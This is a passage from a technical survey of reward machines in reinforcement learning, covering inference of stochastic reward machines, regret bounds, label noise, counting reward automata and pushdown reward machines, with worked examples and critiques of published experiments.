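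Their inference algorithm always produces a reward-deterministic machine, even if the true machine is not one. For the coffee task, the inferred machine has a single state for "has coffee, quality unknown", from which {office} gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The agent loses no useful information, because it couldn't have told the two kinds of coffee apart before delivery.

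Finite reward-deterministic machines can only approximate some tasks. In one example, hot coffee goes cold with probability 0.1 at each step, unseen by the agent, and the agent earns a reward only for delivering hot coffee to the office. Two machine states, hot and cold, describe the coffee perfectly. But a delivery after n steps earns the reward with probability 0.9ⁿ, which differs for every n, so a reward-deterministic machine would need a new state for each additional step.

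### Inferring the machine from labels and rewards

The algorithm adapts L*, Angluin's 1987 method for learning finite automata by querying a teacher. The learner can ask whether a given word belongs to the target language (a *membership query*) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an *equivalence query*). If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample. A reinforcement learning agent has no such teacher, so it has to answer both kinds of query by acting in the environment.

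The agent keeps its data in an observation table. Each row is a history of labels and rewards, such as "{coffee}, 0", and each column is a possible continuation that ends in a label, such as "{office}". Each cell counts how often the agent received each reward after observing the row's history and then the column's continuation.

The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Check the table for two kinds of gap. If some row extended by one label and reward resembles no existing state, add it as a row. If two rows look alike but become different after the same label and reward, add the continuation that separates them as a column.
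2. Fill each gap with a membership query. The agent builds a temporary reward machine for the string in question, with its own Q-table, and runs a fixed number of episodes to collect data on it.
3. Once no gaps remain, build a hypothesis machine from the table and make an equivalence query. The agent runs up to a fixed number of Q-learning episodes with the hypothesis machine and looks for a string of labels and rewards that the machine makes impossible.
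4. If it finds one, add the string and all its prefixes to the table and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

A counterexample must be impossible under the hypothesis, not merely improbable, so a machine that gives a reward probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9 can pass every equivalence query. The algorithm relies on a statistical test in step 1 to detect such differences.

#### The test that separates states

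Suppose reward g followed one string in a fraction f of N observations, and another string in a fraction f′ of N′ observations. The algorithm treats the strings as different if, for some reward g in Γ,

|f − f′| > √(½ ln(2/C)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′)

This condition comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how much an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. C sets the accepted risk of error. Dohmen and colleagues suggest C = 1/M³, where M is the number of samples collected so far, so the test becomes stricter as data accumulate.

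The last section showed that Stochastic Reward Machine Inference can't learn to record whether the agent is carrying coffee when deliveries fail 10% of the time. This test can, because arriving at the office with coffee gives a reward of 1 in about 90% of cases, and arriving without it never does. At M = 100,000, the right-hand side is about 8.4/√N when N = N′, so 87 observations of each string are enough to detect the gap of 0.9. Detecting a gap of 0.05 between two unreliable coffee machines would take about 28,000 observations of each string. Each count is for a whole history, so a delivery after three empty labels doesn't add to the count for a delivery after two.

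Two histories that fail the test with each other may both pass it with a third. For example, a history with a success rate of 0.7 may be compatible with one at 0.9 and one at 0.5. The algorithm therefore assigns each history to a representative, which is the compatible history with the most data. Each state of the hypothesis machine combines a representative with the last reward received, and the transition probabilities are the observed reward frequencies. Where the data fall below a minimum, the machine moves to a sink state. Reaching this state counts as a counterexample, which prompts further exploration.

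This construction requires a finite Γ because rewards are part of the strings. If rewards varied continuously, hardly any string would occur twice and the test would have nothing to compare. Stochastic Reward Machine Inference, by contrast, tolerates rewards that vary continuously within a known bound but can't represent a random event that changes the machine state.

Dohmen and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges in the limit and that the product process built from a machine correctly simulates the original task. The convergence result does not establish how many episodes are needed before the learned machine is likely to be good.

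### Regret when the agent knows the machine

Later work gives finite guarantees under stronger assumptions. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, assume that the agent knows the whole machine, including its probabilities, and observes its current state. Their example is a warehouse robot that collects and delivers an item. With probability 0.2 the item is not ready, and with probability 0.1 the delivery point is occupied. In either case the robot waits and tries again. Observing the machine state is a natural assumption here, since the robot can see whether it has the item.

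They measure learning by *regret*, the total expected reward the agent loses by following its own policies instead of an optimal one. Let H be the number of steps per episode, T the total number of steps, |S| the number of environment states, |A| the number of actions and |U| the number of machine states. With probability at least 1 − φ, for any chosen φ between 0 and 1, the regret of their algorithm UCBVI-PRM is at most

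72ι √(H|S||A|T) + 2500 ι² H²|S|²|A|^(3/2) + 4H √(ιT), with ι = ln(6|U||S||A|T/φ)

The number of machine states appears only inside the logarithm. Lin and Zhang give a regret of at least order √(H|U||S||A|T) for a general-purpose algorithm that treats the product process as an unstructured environment with |U||S| states. The difference is a factor of √|U|, which is 32 for the 1,024-state machine for collecting ten items in any order.

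UCBVI-PRM needs less experience than a general-purpose algorithm for the same reason that counterfactual updates work. The agent only has to learn p(s′ | s, a), and every visit to an environment state provides evidence about it, whichever state the machine is in. UCBVI-PRM estimates these probabilities and adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, to encourage exploration. It bases the bonus on how often it has tried action a in s, whereas a general-purpose algorithm would use how often it had tried a in ⟨s, u⟩. It then averages over the next machine state using the known probabilities. It still has to compute a value for every pair ⟨s, u⟩ at every step of the planning horizon, so a larger machine requires more computation but hardly any more experience.

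For the first term of the bound to dominate, Lin and Zhang require T ≥ H³|S|³|A|² and |S||A| ≥ H. In the 108-cell office with four actions and episodes of 100 steps, that means about 2 × 10¹³ steps. Their experiments give better evidence of practical value, since UCBVI-PRM outperformed earlier methods in several environments.

They also consider an agent that explores before it knows the reward. The number of episodes it needs grows as |S|⁵|A|³H²G²/κ², where G is the largest expected reward of any trajectory and κ is the permitted loss from imperfect exploration. Given a good planner, the data then suffice for any reward that depends on history, with any number of machine states. For the office, with G = 1 and κ = 0.1, the formula gives nearly 10¹⁸ episodes, ignoring constant factors.

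### Regret when the agent must learn the probabilities

Bourel and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the reward machine's state, but the agent has to learn the machine's transition probabilities as well as the environment's. In their example, an agent takes laundry to a washing machine that starts with probability 0.95 if the agent has an access card and 0.01 if it doesn't. The task never ends, so they compare the agent's total reward over T steps with T times the best achievable average reward per step.

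Their bounds also contain the quantities D and E. D is the diameter of the product process, which is the expected number of steps between its two most distant states by the fastest route. E is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. The table compares the main terms, without constants and logarithms, for Lin and Zhang's algorithm and for UCRL-PRM-L1, one of two algorithms that Bourel and colleagues propose.

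| | Lin and Zhang | Bourel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's probabilities | known | unknown |
| Task | episodes of H steps | one run without end |
| Regret using the machine's structure | √(H\|S\|\|A\|T) | D √((\|S\|²\|A\| + \|U\|²E) T) |
| Regret of naive learning on the product process | √(H\|U\|\|S\|\|A\|T) | D √(\|U\|²\|S\|²\|A\|T) |

In the right-hand column, the structured algorithm replaces a product of |U|² and |S|² with a sum, because it learns the environment and the machine separately. With 108 cells, four actions, ten machine states and E = 5, the factor multiplying D√T falls from 2,160 to 217. With 1,024 machine states and E = 10, it falls from about 221,000 to 3,245. In the larger case, almost all of the remaining regret comes from learning the machine's probabilities, and Lin and Zhang's agent does not incur that regret.

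The second algorithm, UCRL-PRM-B, replaces the sum with |S||A|K + |U|EK′, where K is the largest number of environment states that can follow a single action and K′ is the largest number of machine states that can follow a single label. Both are small in most grid tasks. For example, K′ = 2 in a task where a coffee machine makes either good or weak coffee.

The bound also depends on the size of the machine through the diameter D. Bourel and colleagues describe a machine whose states form a ring, where D grows in proportion to |U|. For deterministic machines, they prove a sharper bound based on distances among the machine states that can come next, and in the ring these distances don't grow with |U|. They have no such bound for probabilistic machines.

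The naive figures also need caution because they are guarantees, or limits on guarantees, for general-purpose algorithms, which may do better on a particular task. Bourel and colleagues point out that the worst-case environments behind the standard lower bound are not product processes of any reward machine. Their lower bound, of order √(D|S||A|T), uses a deterministic machine and doesn't contain |U| explicitly. They expect it to be loose for probabilistic machines and leave the case of an unobserved machine state to future work.

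### Noise in the labels

The coffee task can involve three kinds of noise, which call for different remedies. If the reward for good coffee varies between 0.8 and 1.2, the reward is noisy. If the coffee is sometimes weak, the transition is noisy. If a sensor reports coffee where there is none, the label is noisy. In that case the event and the true machine state are definite, but the agent's record of them is wrong. A perfect coffee sensor would remove only the label noise. The boundary between these kinds of noise depends partly on the choice of propositions, since a sensor for weak coffee would turn the random transition into two deterministic ones.

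Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, deals with label noise alone and assumes a deterministic machine. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent. Two of the 108 cells have coffee machines. By Bayes' rule, an alarm then means coffee with a probability of only

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

After one alarm, the agent therefore assigns a probability of about 0.65 to u₁ and 0.35 to u₀. It passes these probabilities and the environment state to a neural network, which chooses the action.

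To learn the machine, Prob-IRM samples several definite traces from each uncertain one. A logic-based learner then looks for a machine that balances simplicity against the weight of the traces it fails to explain. Unlike in JIRP, a single contradictory trace doesn't force a revision. The agent knows for certain how each episode ended, and it learns a new machine only when the average disagreement between its final beliefs and the outcomes is too large. Prob-IRM performed about as well as handcrafted machines and better than a recurrent neural network that had to learn its own memory, in grid and continuous environments with different amounts of noise.

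Prob-IRM would not solve the faulty coffee machine, however good its sensors, because it still looks for a deterministic machine.

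## Counting reward automata, which add counters

Stochastic and probabilistic reward machines have only finitely many states, so they can't keep an exact count that may grow without limit. Counting reward automata, which Bester and colleagues introduced in December 2023, keep rewards and transitions deterministic and add counters as memory. A single automaton can then handle the task "observe A some number N of times, then B, then C exactly N times" for every N.

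### The definition, and AABCC traced by hand

A counting reward automaton has machine states U, an initial state u₀ and terminal states F, as a reward machine does, plus k counters. Its configuration is ⟨u, c⟩, where c = (c₁, …, c_k) lists the counter values. These are whole numbers that start at zero and may not fall below it. The transition function is

δ : U × (2^P ∪ {ε}) × {0, 1}^k → (U ∪ F) × ℤ^k

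The automaton's transitions depend on the counters only through a *zero test* Z(c), which gives 0 for each counter that is zero and 1 for each that is not. The transition function δ takes the machine state, the label and the zero test, and returns the next machine state and an integer to add to each counter. The symbol ε stands for an *empty move*, in which the automaton changes configuration without reading a label. The output function ρ takes the same inputs as δ and returns a reward function over environment transitions. In the "constant" version, which is enough for the examples here, ρ returns a number.

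Since a guard can only refer to zero or non-zero, no single transition can check whether a counter equals 5 or whether two counters are equal. The automaton has to count down and see when it reaches zero. The machine that Bester and colleagues give for the A, B, C task works this way, with two non-terminal states and one counter:

- In u₀, {A} adds 1 to the counter.
- In u₀, {B} leads to u₁ if the counter is above zero.
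- In u₁, {C} subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero.
- In u₁, a counter of zero leads to the terminal state t with a reward of 1, whatever the label.

| Label read | Zero test | Machine state | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | u₀ | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| {A} | 1 | u₀ | 1 → 2 | 0 |
| {B} | 1 | u₀ → u₁ | 2 | 0 |
| {C} | 1 | u₁ | 2 → 1 | 0 |
| {C} | 1 | u₁ | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| none (empty move) | 0 | u₁ → t | 0 | 1 |

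The table treats the last transition as an empty move, so the reward arrives with the final C. The published learning algorithm makes exactly one machine transition per environment step, so under that algorithm the reward would arrive one step later.

An ordinary reward machine for the same task needs 21 non-terminal states if N can be as large as 10, and 201 if it can be as large as 100. The counting version always has two and is easy to read, but a quick reader of the diagram in Bester's master's thesis (2024) can miss that the automaton ignores a C that comes before B. Any label without A or B leaves u₀ and the counter unchanged, so the sequence A, C, B, C earns the reward, although it doesn't have the form "N times A, then B, then N times C". A strict version would need another transition that ends the task when C comes before B.

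A second counter lets the automaton handle tasks that use the same number twice. In the mail task from the first section, the agent must make one coffee per item of mail and then deliver everything. The automaton can add 1 to both counters for each item of mail, then subtract 1 from the first for each coffee and 1 from the second for each delivery. With two items of mail, the counters go through (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). After the agent makes the coffees, the first counter is 0, but the second still holds the number of deliveries to make.

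### The claim to model any formal language

Bester and colleagues say their automata can model any reward function that a formal language can express. They rely on the classical result that two counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine.

The proof stores a whole memory in one number. A Turing machine's tape amounts to two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for those to the right. A stack of bits can be read as a binary number, which a counter can hold. The automaton pushes a bit by doubling the number and adding the bit, and pops one by halving the number and taking the remainder. To double a number, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from that number's counter and adds 2 to a spare counter, until the first is empty. The two stacks and the spare take three counters, but their values x, y and z can be stored in a single counter as 2^x · 3^y · 5^z, with a second counter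 used for the arithmetic.

Taken literally, "any formal language" is still too broad, because there are languages that no Turing machine recognises. In his thesis, Bester narrows the claim to decidable languages, for which some procedure always halts with a yes or no answer to whether a string belongs to the language. This class is more sensible because a reward function has to produce its number before the next step.

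The simulation also depends on empty moves, since doubling a counter that holds 1,000 takes 1,000 transitions, which the automaton must make before it reads the next label. The published learning algorithm has no empty moves and applies δ once after each environment step. Bester considers this an advantage of counters over stacks and tapes because it makes reward assignment simple.

Without empty moves, the automaton is much weaker than a Turing machine. Suppose the agent sees a sequence of n letters, each A or B, and must then visit the same letters in reverse order. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences, and the automaton has to tell them all apart. With three machine states and two counters that change by at most 1 per label, it can reach at most 3(n + 1)² configurations after n letters. For n = 20 that is 1,323 configurations for 1,048,576 sequences, so many sequences lead to the same configuration,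 and the automaton can't treat them differently afterwards. With more counters, the same problem appears at longer sequences, because the number of configurations grows as a power of n while the number of sequences doubles with each letter. A single stack, the memory that pushdown reward machines add, makes reversal easy.

An agent can therefore train only with automata that update their counters as the environment steps. These automata can express conditions such as "as many C as A" and "equally many A, B and C", which takes them well beyond regular languages, though they are still far from able to express every algorithm.

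### What a limit on episode length changes

The learning method also limits each episode to H steps. Bester and colleagues use H to derive a limit Γ on every counter, equal to H times the largest increment in δ. They need this limit to make the product process finite, so that a table can hold its values.

But if label sequences can have at most H labels, the tasks become regular. There are only finitely many such sequences, and every finite set of sequences is a regular language because a finite automaton can give each possible history its own state. An ordinary reward machine can therefore express any task with a fixed horizon.

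Bester proves this in his thesis with a more compact construction, which gives each configuration of the counting automaton its own machine state. The flattened machine has (Γ + 1)^k times as many states as the original. For Γ = 100, that is 101 times as many with one counter and 10,201 times as many with two. The number of transitions grows by a smaller factor, ((Γ + 1)/2)^k, because the counting automaton already needs separate transitions for zero and non-zero counters.

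These figures are for a mechanical conversion, not the smallest possible machine. In the A, B, C task with H = 100, a successful sequence has 2N + 1 labels, so N can't exceed 49. A reward machine then needs 50 states for the counts from 0 to 49 before B and 49 states for the number of Cs remaining after B. The total is 99 non-terminal states, about half of the 202 that the general construction would produce.

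At a fixed horizon, a reward machine can express any task that counters let the agent solve. Counters help the person who writes the machine, because the description is smaller and doesn't have to change when H or N does. Bester points out that the name of a flattened state, such as "state 57", doesn't show which counts it stands for, and that a mistake in a machine with thousands of states is nearly impossible to find. He also compared programs that build the two kinds of machine for the mail task and found the ones for flattened machines significantly more complex, measured by the number of independent paths through the code.

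Based on the proof, a designer can also write and check the counting automaton, then use a program to list its configurations and produce a reward machine that nobody needs to read. Any algorithm for reward machines can run on the result.

### Counterfactual Q-Learning

The learning algorithm, Counterfactual Q-Learning, extends Q-learning for reward machines from machine states to configurations. After a real environment step from s to s′ with label ℓ = L(s, a, s′), it performs the following update for every non-terminal machine state u and every combination of counter values c:

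Q(s, u, c, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, u, c, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, c′, a′) ]

Here u′, c′ and r are the machine state, counter values and reward that the automaton would have produced from ⟨u, c⟩. As before, the term with γ is zero if the task ends.

Suppose all estimates are zero, α = 0.5, and the agent steps onto C and then off it before it has seen any A. Neither move actually earns a reward. But any step from the configuration ⟨u₁, 0⟩ would complete the task, so the estimate for moving off C in that configuration rises to 0.5. The next time the agent steps onto C, the estimate for ⟨u₁, 1⟩ can use this value, because the step would have reduced the counter from 1 to 0. On later visits, the estimate for ⟨u₁, 2⟩ can use those for ⟨u₁, 1⟩, and so on. The agent can therefore learn what to do with three C left to observe without ever having been in that situation.

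Bester and colleagues prove that the tabular algorithm converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The proof for reward machines still applies, provided the automaton's configuration does not affect the environment's transitions.

#### The number of updates

Each environment step requires one update per configuration. The printed algorithm lets the counters run from 1 to Γ, which must be a slip, because every episode starts with the counters at zero. With zero included, there are |U| · (Γ + 1)^k updates:

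| Machine states | Counters | Counter range | Updates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 100 | 202 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 48 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 to 100 | 30,603 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 to 100 | 3,090,903 |

The number of machine states has little effect on the amount of work, but each additional counter multiplies it by Γ + 1. With three states and two counters that each go up to 100, a training run of 100,000 steps would take about 3 billion updates. In the office grid, which has 108 cells and four actions, the Q-table would have about 13 million entries. Flattening the automaton into a reward machine gives a larger diagram but the same amount of work, since the reward machine has a state for each configuration and Q-learning for reward machines updates all of them.

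As a remedy, Bester and colleagues suggest caching the counter values observed so far and updating only those. If N never exceeds 3, the 202 updates fall to 8. Learning should still converge, because any configuration the agent keeps reaching enters the cache and receives updates from then on.

With the cache, the agent learns nothing about counts it has not seen, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. If the updates instead cover the full range, an agent trained only on N = 1, 2 and 3 also learns values for a count of 50, because the counterfactual steps fill in the whole table. The automaton is correct for every N in either case, but the policy can handle a new N only if the updates have covered it.

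### LetterEnv, and whether the comparison is fair

The main test domain, LetterEnv, is a small grid with letters on some of its cells. (The thesis uses the name LetterWorld.) One cell shows A until the agent has observed it N times, and B from then on. Other letters stay where they are and are always available. The agent moves in four directions and sees its position and the letter there, if any. It does not know N, which changes from episode to episode. (The paper draws N uniformly from all natural numbers, which is impossible, since no such distribution exists. In the thesis, N has a geometric distribution in the description and is uniform on 1, 2 and 3 in the tabular experiments.)

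For the published experiment, Bester and colleagues used a slightly longer task: N times A, then B, then C, then N times D. Over 40 independent trials, they measured how many environment steps each method needed to learn to solve it. Counterfactual Q-Learning trained one policy on one counting automaton. The baselines were the single-table version of Q-learning for reward machines and a variant with reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. Both baselines received a separate reward machine and had to learn a separate policy for each value of N. Counterfactual Q-Learning needed far fewer steps than either baseline.

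This comparison favours the counting automaton more than it should. The paper uses separate reward machines for each N because no single one can express the task for all N. But a single reward machine with one state per count could cover the finitely many values of N in any experiment. The baselines lost largely because they had to restart learning for each N, which has little to do with whether the memory consists of counters or states.

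Bester's later thesis supports this reading. He proves that Counterfactual Q-Learning and its counterpart for reward machines are equally sample-efficient in episodes of limited length if the reward machine is the flattened counting automaton, in which case the two algorithms perform the same updates. He also repeated the LetterEnv experiment with N between 1 and 3, one flattened machine for the baseline, 100,000 environment steps and 100 runs. The two learning curves were nearly identical, and both methods clearly beat plain Q-learning on the same product process.

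The thesis also contains a good explanation of why plain Q-learning falls behind. Bester simulated an agent that moves at random and found that its chance of completing the task drops steeply as N goes from 1 to 7. A method that learns only from real rewards therefore has less and less to learn from. He then measured how much reward per training step entered the memory from which a deep Q-network draws its examples. Without counterfactual experiences, the amount fell sharply as N grew. With them, it stayed almost constant, because a step can produce a reward from some imagined configuration even when the real task has failed. (He ran this test with reward machines, but the argument is the same for counters.)

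*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) reports a consistent result. Its machines, which are based on runtime monitors, learned LetterEnv faster than plain Q-learning on counting automata but more slowly than Counterfactual Q-Learning.

LetterEnv is a weaker test of counting than it seems. The best policy is to return to the first cell until it shows B, then visit the remaining letters as the task requires. In the A, B, C version, the episode ends automatically once the agent has observed C often enough, so the agent never has to decide when to stop. The counter determines when the reward comes, but the best move depends only on the machine state and the agent's position.

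This also hides a small violation of the convergence theorem's assumptions. With N uniform on 1, 2 and 3, the first cell turns to B after one A with probability 1/3, and after three A with certainty. The agent can't see how many A remain, so what happens next depends on the count that the counter stores. A counterfactual update for a count of 1 therefore has the wrong probability if it uses a real step taken at a count of 3. In LetterEnv the error affects the estimated values but doesn't change the best move. It might matter in a task where the agent had to act differently for different counts.

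### The mail-and-coffee task

The second experiment uses the mail task in the office grid. Unlike in LetterEnv, the agent can fail by doing too much. It fails as soon as it makes one coffee too many, and it also fails if it breaks a decoration.

The counting automaton has three non-terminal states, for collecting mail, making coffee and delivering, and two counters. It stays the same whatever the maximum amount of mail. Bester and colleagues compared it with reward machines, which grew quickly as the maximum increased. They grew because a reward machine has to track both how much mail there was and how many coffees are still missing while the agent makes coffee. By a rough count, this takes M(M + 1)/2 states for up to M items, and collecting and delivering add about 2M more. The total is 13 states for three items, 76 for ten and 5,251 for a hundred.

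This is the most convincing result for counting automata because it concerns the size of the description, which is where their advantage lies. The paper also reports that Counterfactual Q-Learning learned the task significantly faster than the reward machine baselines in every case, based on five trials. When Bester repeated the experiment in his thesis with one to three items of mail and 100 runs, Counterfactual Q-Learning and the flattened reward machine again performed alike. Plain Q-learning lagged further behind them than in LetterEnv because the task is harder to complete by chance.

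### Larger environments, sub-policies and reward shaping

Tables of values don't work when the environment state is continuous, so Bester also tested a version with neural networks. In his PuckWorld task, the agent controls a puck on a plane and has to stay close to three moving targets in a fixed order, for N steps each, while an enemy pursues it. Twelve continuous quantities describe the positions of the puck, targets and enemy, as well as the puck's velocity. The automaton has three states and three counters that hold the number of steps remaining for each target.

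Bester's algorithm, Counterfactual-DQN, needed far less experience than the reward machine baseline. With a detailed reward at every step, it was about as good after 100,000 samples as the baseline was after 400,000. Bester attributes this difference to Counterfactual-DQN performing four times as many training steps on its network for each step in the environment. The counters don't explain it, and the baseline could make the same change with the same extra computation. The experiment used only ten runs per method.

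Two further additions use the counting structure more directly. The first is a hierarchical method that learns a separate sub-policy for each possible change of configuration and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It learned quickly in both grid tasks, but in LetterEnv it settled on suboptimal policies, as did its counterpart for reward machines. Bester also proves that the two hierarchical methods are equally sample-efficient.

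The other addition is a form of reward shaping designed for counting automata. It improved on Counterfactual Q-Learning in both grid tasks, whereas the existing automatic shaping method for reward machines failed to solve them when applied to the flattened machines. Here the counting automaton seems to help the learner as well as the designer. But the two shaping methods differ in design as well as in the machine they work on, so a better shaping method for flattened machines might do just as well.

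### Who supplies the automaton

In all these experiments, a person designs the automaton or at least checks it before training begins. Bester and colleagues argue that language models can make this easier, and they tested this with ChatGPT in late 2023. The task was to fetch a single piece of mail and hand it to someone without damaging any decorations. They listed the relevant events and asked first for a formal language describing the task, then for an automaton that recognises that language. ChatGPT returned a language with a single word, "mail, then delivery", and a correct automaton with states for the start, mail collected, mail delivered and failure.

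They ran ten trials with this automaton, using a neural network in place of the table. Counterfactual Q-Learning and the reward machine baseline had to perform similarly, and did, because the task is regular and the automaton never changes its counters. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT could write a small finite automaton from a careful description, but it doesn't test whether a language model can choose counters and increments correctly, which is the difficult part of the new formalism.

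The alternative is to infer the automaton from experience, as JIRP does for reward machines. No published method appears to do this for counting automata, and Bester does not list it as future work in his thesis. Recent work on inference covers only finite machines. Parac and colleagues learn them from noisy labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses a SAT encoding to recover both the labelling function and the transitions for a fixed set of machine states. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers environments that the agent only partly observes.

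JIRP would make slow progress in LetterEnv. After traces with N = 1, 2 and 3, it would settle on a reward machine that is correct for those values. The first episode with N = 4 could then contradict that machine and force JIRP to search for one with more states. A learner that could propose a counter might find the general rule from the first few traces and never have to revise it.

Such a learner is possible in principle, because there are only finitely many counting automata for a given number of machine states, number of counters and largest increment, and a solver could search them in order of size. It would have to track counter values along every stored trace, which enlarges the formula. It would also need a rule for when to add a counter, because if any machine fits a finite set of traces, some ordinary reward machine fits them just as well. The data alone can't show whether the agent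 has seen the beginning of an unlimited count or the whole of a short one.

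## Pushdown reward machines, which add a stack

A stack is a list in which only the top item can be read or removed, so the last item in is the first out. A reward machine needs this kind of memory to check that an agent has visited a list of places in reverse order. Counters can't check this if they update only once per environment step. Varricchione and colleagues proposed pushdown reward machines in August 2025 and published an extended version that November. One of their motivating examples is a search-and-rescue robot that has to leave a site by the same safe route it took in.

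### The definition, and a route traced by hand

A pushdown reward machine has machine states U, an initial state u₀ and terminal states F, as before. It also has a finite stack alphabet Γ (a new use of this letter) and a symbol Z that is on the stack at the start. The transition function is

δ : U × (2^P ∪ {ε}) × (Γ ∪ {ε}) → (U ∪ F) × Γ*

The transition function takes the machine state, the label and the top stack symbol, and returns the next machine state and a string of symbols that replaces the top one. The machine *pops* the top symbol if the string is empty, and *pushes* symbols if the string adds them above the old one. As with counting automata, ε in place of a label stands for an empty move. The output function ρ takes the same inputs and returns a number. The configuration is ⟨u, ζ⟩, where u is the machine state and ζ is the whole stack. To keep the machine deterministic, the definition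 forbids a choice between an empty move and reading a label.

In the example task, the agent must find a treasure in a maze and return to the start by the same route in reverse. The labelling function outputs the direction of each move, along with "treasure" or "start" when the agent steps onto that cell. In state u₀, the machine pushes each direction onto the stack, and it moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the treasure. From then on, the machine pops the top direction at each move, and the agent must move in the opposite direction. The task ends with a reward of −1 if the agent makes a wrong move, or 1 if a correct move takes it to the starting cell.

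| Label | Machine state | Stack afterwards, top first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| {up} | u₀ | up, Z | 0 |
| {up} | u₀ | up, up, Z | 0 |
| {right, treasure} | u₀ → u₁ | right, up, up, Z | 0 |
| {left} | u₁ | up, up, Z | 0 |
| {down} | u₁ | up, Z | 0 |
| {down, start} | u₁ → t | Z | 1 |

Two non-terminal states are enough for routes of any length, but two details are easy to miss in the diagram. The last transition checks that the agent is on the starting cell but not that the stack is empty. If the outward route crossed the starting cell a second time, the agent gets the reward after retracing only the last part of the route. The labelling function also returns a direction when a wall blocks the move, so a blocked move to the left still goes onto the stack. The agent must later move right to cancel it, which can take the agent off its route.

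### What a stack adds

A valid route in the maze task can be defined recursively as either the treasure alone, or a move, then a valid route, then the opposite move. Regular languages can't express such nesting to unlimited depth, but deterministic context-free languages can. These are the languages of LR grammars, which compilers use to parse programs. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that a designer could write a grammar and have software translate it into a machine, but they leave this to future work.

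In theory, pushdown reward machines are more expressive than counting automata with one counter and less expressive than those with two or more. A counter amounts to a stack with one kind of symbol above a bottom marker. The 2025 preprint by Varricchione and colleagues translates adding m to the counter into pushing m symbols, and subtracting m into a series of empty moves that each pop one symbol. Two counters can simulate any stack.

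That simulation relies on empty moves and is inefficient. Varricchione and colleagues show that the number of counter configurations a counting automaton needs to check reversed strings grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of labels. An automaton without empty moves can't reach that many. Conversely, a single stack can't handle the mail-and-coffee task. So for machines that make one transition per step, neither class contains the other.

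Flattening the maze machine for episodes of limited length requires a separate state for each possible stack. Routes of up to ten moves in four directions give 1,398,101 stacks, while a counter that goes up to ten has only 11 values. A stack can therefore shorten the description of a task far more than a counter can.

### How much of the stack the policy sees

The large number of possible stacks also makes learning harder. The states of the product process are triples ⟨s, u, ζ⟩, and a *full-stack policy* chooses an action for each triple. Varricchione and colleagues also define a *top-k policy*, which depends only on s, u and the top k symbols of the stack. The machine still uses the whole stack to determine the rewards.

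With |Γ| ≥ 2 symbols, there are (|Γ|^(k+1) − 1)/(|Γ| − 1) possible strings of up to k symbols. If k is the greatest possible stack height, this is also the number of complete stacks. That height is at most n · m · (e + 1), where n is the episode length, m is the largest number of symbols one transition can push, and e is the largest number of symbol-pushing empty moves that can occur between two labels.

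| What the policy sees | Possibilities with one stack symbol | With four stack symbols |
|---|---|---|
| top symbol | 2 | 5 |
| top two symbols | 3 | 21 |
| whole stack, up to 10 high | 11 | 1,398,101 |
| whole stack, up to 20 high | 21 | about 1.5 × 10¹² |

In a 5 × 5 maze with two machine states, a top-1 policy has to cover at most 250 situations, while a full-stack policy may have to cover about 70 million, even if routes are limited to ten moves.

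#### When the top symbols are enough

On the way back through the maze, the top symbol alone determines the correct move. Varricchione and colleagues give a general condition under which the top k symbols are enough. They call two states of the product process *k-equivalent* if both have the same s, u and top k stack symbols. If all k-equivalent states have the same optimal value and the same set of optimal actions, the best top-k policy has the same value as the best full-stack policy from every state.

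This condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is four moves from the start of its recorded route. The final reward is then worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. After a detour, the agent might be in the same cell with the same top symbol but have ten moves left, so the reward would be worth only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. The values differ although the correct move is the same. k-equivalent states only need to share an optimal action, because a top-k policy can then choose that action in all of them.

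Checking the condition also takes a lot of computation. The proposed procedure limits the height of the stack and computes the optimal value of every state in the product process. It requires the environment's transition probabilities and must consider every stack within the limit, which a top-k policy is meant to avoid. For large tasks, a designer will usually have to argue from the task itself that the condition holds, as in the maze.

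Even if a good top-k policy exists, Q-learning may not find it. After a pop, the new top symbol may come from a part of the stack that the agent couldn't see. The process the agent observes is then not Markov, so the usual convergence proof doesn't apply.

#### When they are not

Suppose the stack lists rooms to clean, and each room needs different supplies from a storage room. An agent that sees the whole list can collect everything in one trip, but one that sees only the next room may have to return repeatedly for more.

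Varricchione and colleagues measured this kind of loss in PaintWorld. Each episode starts with one to five paint symbols on the stack, and the agent requests soap to clean the stains. The penalty for requesting i units of soap is i/(i + 1), so one request for five units has a penalty of 0.83, while five requests for one unit have a total penalty of 2.5. They trained five agents for 500 episodes each, and the k-th agent saw the top k symbols. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the one that saw all five learned the optimal policy.

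The loss can be small if the agent chooses well. If surplus soap does no harm, the best fixed request for an agent that sees one symbol is five units. The average penalty is then 0.83, compared with 0.71 for an agent that always requests the right amount.

### Counterfactual updates over stacks

The preprint used plain Q-learning and a hierarchical method. In the conference version, Varricchione and colleagues added counterfactual updates. After each environment step, the algorithm updates the values for every machine state paired with every stack the agent has seen so far in training. This restriction to observed stacks resembles the cache Bester and colleagues suggested for counter values.

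The number of updates per step depends on how many different stacks have been observed. With two machine states and 1,000 observed stacks, each step requires 2,000 updates. This is manageable if the stack holds one of a few fixed lists, but in a maze almost every new route adds new stacks.

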